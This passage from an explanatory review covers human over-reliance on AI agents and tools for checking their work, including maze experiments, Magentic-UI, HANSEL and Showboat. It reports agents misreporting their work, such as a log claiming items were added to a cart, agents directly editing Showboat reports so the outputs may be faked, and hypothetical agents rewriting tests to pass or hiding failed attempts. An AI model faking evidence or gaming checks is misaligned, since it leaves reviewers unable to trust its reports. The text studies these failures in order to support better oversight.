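When people saw only a suggestion, they over-relied on it more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the large mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided. They made no clear difference in the small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in the medium ones. Written directions did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size, presumably because following them square by square was tedious.

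Both kinds of explanation contained the same route but differed in how much effort it took to check. In a further test with only 15 people, the highlighted line turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. A separate experiment paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they over-relied less when they could earn 50 cents. In terms of the rule, the highlighted route lowered c and the higher payment raised L.

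Whenever the AI got a maze wrong, its explanation showed a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. Most agents' work doesn't expose errors this way. The shop's 40-second video doesn't show the fault, which occurs in a case the video leaves out. A clearer video would be easier to watch but wouldn't help reviewers catch more errors, so it would lower c and leave q near zero. The maze result supports making evidence easier to check only where the evidence would look different if the work were wrong.

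### Making people think before they see the answer

If habit is the problem, an interruption might help. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to make themselves think before settling on a diagnosis, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 people. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a similar-tasting ingredient that had less. A simulated AI gave advice and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

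Some people saw the advice and its explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of choices in the ordinary designs and 48% in the designs that forced them to think. On those questions, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs, 27% in the forcing designs and 49% with no AI, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

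For the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs did no better than the ordinary ones (33% of decisions correct against 35%). Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people also relying less on the AI's correct advice.

The data only partly support the forcing designs' reputation for being unpopular. People found these designs more complex, and they did best on the questions with bad advice in the conditions that they trusted and liked least. But on a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and average preference was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was significant.

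The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, but they also benefited the most. When choosing the ingredient, they followed bad advice 57% of the time, down from 77%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. A company that dropped the forced step because its keenest reviewers complained might be removing it from the people it helps most.

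These results fit either explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a forcing function can also be seen as changing how much extra effort it takes to check the AI's choice, because people who have made their own choice have already done much of that work.

The economic account seems better at explaining why people skip a check they know they could make. It predicted the effects of the bonus and the highlighted route, which habit alone would not. It explains omissions less well, since a reviewer can only weigh the effort of a check she has thought of. The shop's developer left out the one check in the table worth making, trying the button on a shipped order, because she didn't think of it. A bonus might have made her watch the video twice. Having to write down the cases she cared about before opening the report might have helped her notice that one was missing.

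### From advice to action

All of these experiments used aids that monitor or advise. The flight aid recommended a button, the maze AI an exit and the nutrition AI an ingredient, and in each case a person took the action. An agent acts itself and then reports on what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did study people judging agents' finished runs, but they compared ways of summarising a run, not the effects of higher stakes, easier checks or forced thinking. Predictions about how those remedies would affect people reviewing agents' work are therefore extrapolated from the maze and nutrition experiments.

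Automation bias could be weaker or stronger in people reviewing an agent's work than it was in Skitka's participants. A reviewer of a finished run can take her time, whereas Skitka's participants had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. But participants who doubted the flight aid could check accurate gauges on the same screen, while a developer who doubts an agent's report may only be able to check it against other things the agent produced.

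Review becomes harder as software grows. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that no person or agent reviews all of a large organisation's code, so reviewers will lack the evidence they need unless the system around the agent has recorded it. She adds that reviewers could appear ineffective because the interface hid that evidence. Researchers who count how many faulty runs people accept should therefore check whether those people could have caught the faults. If they could not, a bonus or a warning would only make them spend longer on the same inadequate evidence.

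### Over-reliance on agents that test software

Software testing is a good place to look for over-reliance on agents that take actions, because other people rely on the agent's work as evidence. Enoiu defines a test agent as an agent that works within a testing process, observes changes to the software, keeps explicit testing goals, and creates, selects or runs tests. It may delegate work to other agents and rewrite its tests when the software changes. The engineer who used to design the tests now supervises the agent.

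Enoiu lists twelve forms of over-reliance, which fall into six groups. The shop examples are additions.

| What the engineer leaves to the agent | Forms of over-reliance | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Test goal, test strategy | The agent aims to show that cancellation works, and nobody asks for a test of refusal. |
| Saying what the results show | Claim, reason, evidence, test argument, test execution | The summary reports a successful test run, and nobody notices that it skipped two tests. |
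| Deciding what counts as correct | Oracle (the source of the expected result) | The agent records "cancelled" as the right outcome for a shipped order. |
| Sharing out the work | Delegation | One agent asks another to test shipped orders, and nobody checks that it did. |
| Changing the tests later | Regeneration, maintenance | After a redesign, an agent rewrites the refusal test so that it only checks the page layout. |
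| Deciding when to ask for help | Escalation | The agent cannot create a shipped order to test with, and the developer takes its silence as good news. |

Trusting a false claim is a commission error in Skitka's sense. Trusting the agent's choice of goal, or assuming that whatever it doesn't mention is fine, leads to omission errors, which none of the remedies she tested reduced. A list like this may therefore help by prompting an engineer to ask about something the report leaves out.

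Several of these errors can combine. In Enoiu's example, the requirements for an industrial control system change. One agent rewrites the tests for extreme input values and asks a second agent to check how inputs interact. The second reports no failures, but it has covered only single interactions. A third agent reports that an important combination remains untested. An engineer who reads only a "no failures" summary would miss this warning, and would also be assuming that the rewritten tests still check what the old ones did.

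Enoiu calls the list a working taxonomy and suggests testing it on versions of real software with known faults. The study would measure how often engineers accept incorrect claims, challenge or override an agent's output, inspect its evidence, and notice that a testing goal has been lost. The number of challenges is hard to interpret alone, because an engineer who challenged everything would score highly but waste most of her effort. The study would also need versions without the faults, to measure how often engineers reject sound tests.

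## What happened when people checked finished agent runs

Enoiu has only proposed a study of test agents, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have done similar work with the web agent Magentic-UI. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked alongside the agent. In the other two, they judged finished runs, some with right answers and some with wrong ones.

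### Errors that survived a person's supervision

The participants in the first study had used agents before, but not Magentic-UI. Each had it work on three tasks at once. One was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant to the shopping cart. Another was to find every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site and save the names and links in an alphabetical file. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

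| Task | Right | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 8 | – | 1 |
| Tuna recipes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

Another 11 attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes cause errors, so the table is weak evidence of how often the agent fails in general. It also doesn't show what share of errors people caught, because it counts the joint results of the person and the agent. But people could step in at any time, so each wrong result contains an error that somebody missed, tolerated or could not fix.

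In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two. In Skitka's terms, this is a commission error.

In the recipe task, the agent's usual mistake was not scrolling down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the page. Opening the file would not have exposed the error, because a file with some recipes missing looks much like a complete one. One participant did notice that the agent had found five of the six recipes, and decided that this was "probably good enough".

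The aquarium task went worst. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right total. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation (the average price, the highest, or weekends only). The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers marked generously, counting the agent's default choices as right unless the participant had specified something else.

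Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and four looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. People who check this way will notice an absurd total but not one based on an estimated ticket price, because that total is still believable. Three others had doubts about how the agent was working but did not follow them up. One of them noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

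### Why a reasonable process misled people

For the second study, the researchers showed people finished runs and asked them to imagine that they had set the task and come back to it. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the first study. The questions came from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions with definite answers. Beside each answer, the screen showed one of three summaries:

- a flowchart, with the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order
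- a citation display, which justified the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened screenshots
- a requirement list, which set out what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made (for example, that a family buying museum memberships would bring no guests)

Participants always had access to the full trace too. They could answer that the result was correct, that it was incorrect, or that there was not enough information to tell.

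| Display | Faulty answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per question | Times people went back to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 4 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 2 |
| Requirement list | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 8 |

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But faulty runs often follow sensible steps too. One question asked for hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended and that had high ratings from at least 50 reviewers. A sensible agent lists some hikes, opens the reviews, compares the ratings and writes down the hikes that qualify. An agent that misreads one of the review pages goes through the same steps. If, say, 95% of right runs and 85% of wrong runs look sensible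 at this level of detail, a right run is only about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to produce a sensible flowchart, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's mind.

A flowchart can expose a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Another said the flowchart helped find errors only when an overall assumption was wrong. Participants also became suspicious when the agent's route differed from the one they would have taken. This comparison works fairly well for spotting strange routes, but it misses mistakes in carrying out an ordinary one.

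The requirement list starts from the question instead of the agent's actions. One participant ranked it first because, unlike the other displays, it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. But several people felt lost without the order of events, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart". They went back to the full trace to recover it, which may partly explain why they caught more.

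Simply seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Five participants skipped some screenshots when several supported the same point, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

This study can't show which display is best, because each display was tested with different questions and some were probably harder than others. One faulty answer shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong archive of dog genome data, which few people would spot by eye. One shown with the requirement list was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York offers classes before 7am, which immediately sounds doubtful.

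The scoring also favoured the citation display. "Insufficient information" counted as a right verdict on four of the six faulty questions, including both for the citation display but only one each for the flowchart and the requirement list. The percentages rest on few verdicts. They fit 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23, so three verdicts separate each display from the next. People spent over two minutes longer with the requirement list, which might explain some of its lead.

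Participants liked the full trace least, giving it an average rank of 3.00 out of four, against 2.08 for the requirement list. But when the researchers asked eight of them which record would best help them check an answer, they ranked the full trace first.

### A requirement list linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that kept the full trace and put the requirement list next to it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an icon under a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence there. The interface also linked to the websites the agent had visited.

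The design was fairer than in the second study. Twelve new people each judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and the researchers varied which questions went with which interface. The agent, now running on OpenAI's GPT-5, gave two wrong answers in every set of four. Participants could use the web freely but had a target of five minutes per question. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("extremely confident").

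People gave the right verdict 73% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77% with the linked list. When they caught an error, they took 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the list. The range of plausible values for this time difference includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy includes both catching faulty answers and accepting correct ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish average times and confidence scores for each kind of verdict, but not the number of each. The counts below are reconstructed from those averages.

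Twelve people each judged four runs per interface, giving 48 verdicts, 24 on faulty answers and 24 on correct ones. With the linked list, 77.08% of the verdicts were right, or 37 of 48. The results include no case of someone rejecting a correct answer with that interface, so people must have accepted all 24. They therefore caught 13 of the 24 faulty answers.

With the ordinary trace, 72.92% of 48 is 35 right verdicts. Suppose that k of them were catches. People then missed 24 − k faulty answers, accepted 35 − k right answers and rejected k − 11 right ones. The average times for these four groups have to combine into the overall average:

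average time = [270.79k + 251.85(24 − k) + 208.39(35 − k) + 151.31(k − 11)] ÷ 48

This gives 233.67 seconds if k is 12, 232.87 if k is 13 and 232.08 if k is 14. The published average is 232.87 seconds, so k is 13. The confidence scores also give k = 13.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked requirement list |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
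| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

Reviewers missed 11 of the 24 faulty answers with each interface. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the other interface. Their average confidence in those rejections was only 1.5, so they were close to guessing.

### More confidence in wrong verdicts

The linked list did make people more confident when they accepted a faulty answer. Their average confidence rating was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the list, roughly a move from "moderately" towards "quite" confident. The researchers express the size of this change as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Here, a difference of 1.18 points divided by a combined standard deviation of about 1.345 gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples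 lowers to 0.85. By convention, 0.8 or more is a large effect.

| What the person did | Confidence with the ordinary trace | Confidence with the linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a faulty answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Caught a faulty answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were about 1.4 points less sure when it was wrong. A team could use that doubt to decide when to ask for a second review. With the list, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. The averages for wrong answers come from 11 verdicts with each interface, and the plausible range for the effect size g is 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

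False ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement. The ticks looked like the result of a check, but they were what Sun and colleagues call asserted evidence. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident [with] the check mark". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that the ticks contributed, but they did not test the list without them.

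Basing the checklist's ticks on the agent's trace was reasonable for the experiment, because an agent that makes its own checklist would repeat its mistakes there. A separate program that visited the websites and checked each requirement might tick the items more accurately, so the result applies to checklists built from an agent's own claims.

Some of the faulty answers would have been hard to catch from any list of evidence. When asked which Apple board members had not held top executive jobs when they joined, the agent named Susan Wagner and missed two others. Accurate evidence about Wagner would not reveal the missing names. When asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film that met certain conditions, the agent wrongly reported that there was none. All twelve participants felt on at least one question that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said of the agent's search,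 "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

Nine of the twelve mentioned checking parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic. An agent that multiplies the wrong ticket price correctly will pass that check, so by the rule in the previous section, checking the arithmetic is not worth the effort when the price is more likely to be wrong.

### Sample size, questions and realism

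Thirteen catches out of 24 is a rate of 54%, but with so few verdicts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the verdicts as independent when the same twelve people gave them on the same four faulty answers. If the linked list had truly raised the catch rate from 54% to 70%, a study this size would still show no gain about one time in six. The finding is better read as a failure to detect an improvement than as evidence that requirement lists don't help.

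The study's setup probably made catching errors look harder than it is in some ways and easier in others. The researchers preferred questions that nobody could settle from a single screenshot, which are harder than much of what people ask agents to do. But half of the answers were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. Someone who has received forty good answers in a row and wants to get on with other work is unlikely to check as carefully.

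Many participants also repeated the agent's work in their own browsers. The researchers think this may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces, since people who found the answer themselves did not depend on either. Several participants said they would not do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so they would presumably catch fewer errors there.

People checking work they requested themselves might also do better than the participants, who had not asked the questions and had no use for the answers. A parent who wants aquarium tickets knows where the family lives and which days they are free, and the shop's developer knows her own software. In the first study, people changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what was available. The later studies left this out by using questions with fixed answers.

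A better display can help people understand a run even if it doesn't help them judge it. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested an interface for following long runs with eight people, who answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They got 93% right, compared with 80% using an existing dashboard, and were faster on every type of question. But nobody had to decide whether the agent's work was right. At the shop, a developer could answer every question about the agent's run correctly and still merge the faulty cancel button.

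### What experienced developers say they rely on

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly for their jobs, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The paper identifies four rules of thumb that these developers use when reviewing an agent's output.

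The first is to treat the agent's plan as reliable evidence of what it did. One developer said they just looked at the plan and didn't care "what it does in between". Magentic-UI's users made a similar mistake with a reasonable process, but a plan is weaker evidence than a flowchart of the run because the agent writes it before doing anything. The plan would include "find the youth price" whether the agent later found the price or estimated it. The developers had some reason to know this, since one estimated that agents are wrong about why they did something 10% of the time, and are very confident about it.

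The developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. One agreed on test cases with the agent, had it run them and looked at the results, because this was easier than going through the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product needed, nobody would have to read the code at all. That argument works if the tests do capture everything, which for the cancel button would have required a test that the shop refuses to cancel shipped orders.

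A third habit was eyeballing, which meant skimming the agent's summary, its reasons or the names of the functions it had written. One developer read each reason the agent gave, saw that the work was related to it, and concluded that the agent had done the right thing. Another asked the agent to diagram large pull requests so they could check whether the main parts were in place. If the agent has misunderstood its own code, its diagram may be wrong in the same way.

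Finally, the developers tended to trust agents in areas they themselves didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the results agreed, though agreement is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Several developers checked far more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each round of fixes, because an agent fixing one problem may change unrelated code. This repeated work makes it more tempting to rely on a list of test results.

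One researcher on Dhanorkar and colleagues' team saw these habits as risky shortcuts, and another saw them as ways of coping. Their published paper calls them necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper also has Samir Passi as an author, accept that such shortcuts are practical but expect them to lead to poor control of agents. Interviews can't settle the disagreement, because they record what developers say they do, not how many faults they miss.

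The sample also limits what the interviews show. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were heavy users. They mostly gave agents small tasks, where a plan is a better guide to the result because the agent has fewer chances to depart from it. The researchers expect less experienced people to find review harder.

### Changes that pass the tests

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by agents. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from open-source projects and an automated grader tests the result. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a machine had written each change. They would not have merged roughly half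 of the changes that had passed the grader, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

METR measured that inconsistency by giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect taste or changing standards, and METR scores the agents as a percentage of this 68%.

The maintainers rejected some of the passing changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests seldom cover, so the result doesn't mean that half of them were broken. They rejected others for damaging unrelated code or failing to solve the original problem, and these cases are evidence against treating tests as a guarantee. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so more recent agents might do better. The maintainers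 also had advantages that most reviewers lack. They knew the projects well, and METR paid them by the hour with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

### What reviewers look at

Believing that AI wrote code seems to change how people spend their time reviewing it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools were common, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the output of an invented AI tool. Half of the participants saw a given passage with the label, and half saw the same passage without it.

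People's eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. But the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. The researchers use that distance to measure thoroughness, since short jumps suggest close reading. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt shown in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background, which is sensible because a prompt can tell a reviewer what the code was meant to do.

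The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. It may have, because in an earlier eye-tracking study that Khojah and colleagues cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. In another study they cite, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. This matches the habit the developers described in interviews, and it could lead reviewers to miss faults that the tests don't cover.

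Outside experiments, many of these reviews may not happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. In 84.0% of them, there was no recorded review or only other agents had reviewed the change. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

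*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could come from closer scrutiny, more faults, or the repeated reviewing after each fix that the interviewed developers complained about.

Repository records also miss some human checks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out that maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. In that case, the record would look the same as if the maintainer had read only the agent's report.

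## Evidence that reviewers can open, replay and re-run

A maintainer who reads only an agent's report can't find a fault that the report leaves out, however carefully she reads. She has to check what the agent did, and some reports make that much easier than others. Inspectability is the ability to get from a claim to the raw record behind it and to test that record. The shop agent's claim that "customers can cancel an order until it ships" was not inspectable because it didn't link to any record. A link to a line in the log would have let the developer see the record, but to test it she would also have needed a way to repeat the command on an order she chose.

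Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them. They define a related quality, verifiability, by its outcome:

verifiability = average agreement between a person's judgement and the true verdict

If an agent handed over a complete, searchable log that nobody opened, its work would be inspectable but would score badly for verifiability. Like any single accuracy score, the verifiability score can also hide a reviewer's failure to catch faults.

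Wang and colleagues also argue that the tests an AI writes along with its code are not independent evidence, because the user has to check the tests too. They prefer visual previews and interactive summaries, especially for people who don't program. But a preview can be anything from a screenshot to a working copy of the program, and a reviewer can do far more with the working copy.

### Live pages from the agent's run

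*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system for checking the work of web agents after they finish. The researchers first measured how much of a run a reviewer needs to see. Two of them spent about 20 hours labelling 96 runs. The agents took 12.26 steps and visited 5.18 pages on average, but a reviewer needed only 3.09 steps and 2.20 pages to trace how they reached their answers. The rest was homepages, scrolling, abandoned searches and pages that blocked the agent.

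One task was to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student on Apartments.com. The agent switched on the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A plain link to the site might not preserve the search, so the reviewer would have to rebuild it before she could see the mistake. HANSEL rebuilds it for her:

1. A program turns the log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
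2. A language model receives the question, the agent's answer and the list. It picks the pages that the answer rests on, and the exact words on each that matter, such as a filter or a price.
3. The interface opens each of those pages in a live browser and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices.
4. It highlights the chosen words in red.

The reviewer sees "Highland Park" in red, types "Detroit" over it, and gets the right list with the filter and the sort order still in place.

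Zhang and colleagues compared the model's choice of evidence pages with their own. The model picked 227 pages. The researchers had also marked 80.2% of these as evidence (the precision), and the model found 86.3% of all the pages they had marked (the recall). It therefore picked about 45 surplus pages and missed about 29. A surplus page takes the reviewer a few seconds, but a missing one could be where the agent went wrong. At most 29 of the 96 runs (30%) lacked a page, and fewer if some runs lacked several.

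The model was also right about 446 of the 532 pieces of text it chose to highlight (83.8%). Some of the others were irrelevant, and some weren't on the page at all because the model had mistaken its own reasoning for page content. A tool meant to help people check for fabrication can therefore fabricate text itself, though reviewers have some protection because they can see that the words are missing from the page.

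HANSEL has a more serious gap that the scores don't measure. It looks for the pages behind the agent's answer, whether or not the answer is right, and its instructions tell the model to drop blocked pages and abandoned plans. Suppose the shop's owner asks about a supplier's returns, and the agent tries the supplier's policy page, hits a login screen, and takes "30 days" from an old forum post. HANSEL would show the forum post with "30 days" in red and leave out the login screen, which is the best reason to doubt the answer. The researchers labelled the runs by the same rule, so this omission wouldn't lower the score.

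HANSEL does better when the agent looked nothing up. One agent, asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, noted that it was answering from "domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, and a reviewer would be unlikely to mistake an empty screen for support.

A price on a live page may change between the run and the review. The reviewer then can't tell whether the agent misread the page or the site changed, unless the harness saved a screenshot during the run. Repeating an agent's clicks is harmless for a search, but it could place a second order if the run ended in a purchase.

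### Faster checking, similar accuracy

Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers from agents. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer themselves, rather than just reject a wrong one. The counts in the table come from the published percentages.

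| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the person's final answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers by the agent that people kept | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Faulty answers by the agent that people put right | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is well supported and hardly changes when the trials with wrong final answers are included. The difference in accuracy is not significant (p = .29). For the faulty answers alone, accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with HANSEL, but there were so few trials that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points worse to 32 points better. People may also have noticed more errors than they fixed, since someone who saw a mistake but submitted a different wrong answer counts as a failure.

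Screen recordings show that people given source links often redid the task in their own browser. One participant repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. In 10 of the 42 successful trials with source links, people went to their own browser before looking at anything the agent had provided. With HANSEL, people started on an evidence page in 44 of the 46 successful trials and finished 23 without leaving the interface.

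Redoing the task is slow, but it doesn't depend on the steps the agent took. HANSEL's users started from those steps, and some only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without asking whether those actions were right. That may be why confidence rose by more than a point while accuracy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so it's unclear whether participants became more confident in the wrong ones, as people did with the linked requirement list. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging uncertain steps or adding forcing functions.

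The result probably holds for tasks like these, in which the answer is on a web page and the agent's error is a wrong filter or a misread listing. In such cases, reviewers mostly need to be shown the correct page. A researcher watched every session, which may have made people check more than they would at home.

### Documents that re-run their own commands

Agents do much of their code testing by typing commands, which a reviewer can run again. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) describes a small tool that builds a report from such commands. Willison, a software developer, wanted agents to demonstrate their work to him with few opportunities to cheat.

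The agent passes each command to Showboat, which runs it and adds both the command and its output to the document, so the agent doesn't type the results itself. The agent can add commentary and images in between. Willison also uses the tool for guided tours of a codebase. He tells the agent to include each piece of code by running a command that prints it from the file, so the quoted code comes from the file rather than from the model's memory.

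A Showboat document for the shop could contain a command that asks the shop to cancel a shipped order, with the shop's reply underneath. According to pkg.go.dev's *showboat* (2026), which documents a February 2026 version, Showboat's "verify" command re-runs all the code in the document and lists every output that differs from the recorded one.

Agents can bypass the tool because the document is an ordinary text file. Willison has seen agents edit it directly, so the outputs it shows might not be what the commands produced. He doesn't say how often this happens.

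Running "verify" would expose an agent that changed only an output, but not one that also changed the command to something that just prints the word "Refused". It skips images, so a misleading screenshot would go undetected. It can also raise false alarms. Willison's own example document fetches a project's description from GitHub, so the check will report a difference if anyone rewords that description. At the shop, a test that cancels an order will give a different result the second time, because the order is already cancelled. Willison writes that he isn't entirely convinced by the design of "verify".

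Another command, "pop", deletes the latest entry, and the documentation recommends it for removing a command that failed. This keeps the report readable, but it also lets an agent drop bad attempts without editing anything by hand, so a report with six clean results may have come from many more than six commands.

### Capture, storage and re-running

The edited files show why provenance, the origin and history of an artefact, matters. Even if a trustworthy program captures the output, an agent that can write to where it is stored can change it. To guard against this, the harness can keep its own copy, or the output can go to write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Re-running the commands produces new evidence, so it doesn't rely on the old.

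The table applies each remedy to faults the shop's agent could have introduced, assuming that the agent cannot write to the harness's log.

| What happened | Harness keeps its own log | Write-once storage | Reviewer re-runs the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent typed a refusal message into the report | Exposed, as the log has no such output | Not exposed if the message was false from the start | Exposed |
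| The refusal works 60% of the time and the agent showed one good attempt of four | Exposed if she reads all the attempts | Exposed if every attempt goes into storage | Each re-run has a 40% chance of exposing it |
| The agent broke the refusal after recording it | Exposed if the log includes the version of the code | Not exposed by itself | Exposed if she uses the final version |
| The code refuses only the order number in the test | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
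| The test order belonged to a closed account | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Write-once storage is weak by itself because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. It is useful mainly when the harness captures the evidence, because the log then holds every attempt and the agent can't remove the failures. Re-running is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on a complete history, but catching an intermittent fault takes several tries. If a refusal works 60% of the time, five re-runs have a 92% chance of showing at least one failure.

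None of them helps with the last two rows, because the agent did run the test and would get the same result again. The developer has to change the test by using an order that the agent didn't choose.

A record of a test failing before it passes is also useful evidence for a reviewer. Willison asks his agents to write each test before the code, run it to confirm that it fails, and then write the code that makes it pass. He does this to get better code, but it can also help reviewers spot a faulty test. A test with a stand-in that refuses every cancellation would have passed from the beginning, so the lack of a recorded failure would alert the reviewer to the problem.

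Willison later built a similar tool for video, which he describes in his newsletter post *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026). The agent writes a "storyboard", a text file that lists the pages to open, the buttons to click, the text to type and the words to wait for. The tool then carries out these steps in a browser and records them. In his example, GPT-5.5 wrote the whole storyboard for a demonstration of adding rows to a database from pasted data.

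With the storyboard, a reviewer can read what the agent set up, change a line and film the scene again. In Willison's example, the file includes code that replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, perhaps because an automated browser can't always use the real one. In the video, the application reports that it has copied some text, but a viewer can't tell that the clipboard was a substitute. The video therefore isn't evidence that copying works in an ordinary browser. A reviewer who knows enough code can see the substitution in the storyboard.

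### Machine help in choosing what to inspect

These tools help once a reviewer knows what to look at. A long run contains far more decisions than she can check, so some researchers have tried using a second AI, a monitor, to flag the ones that need a person's attention.

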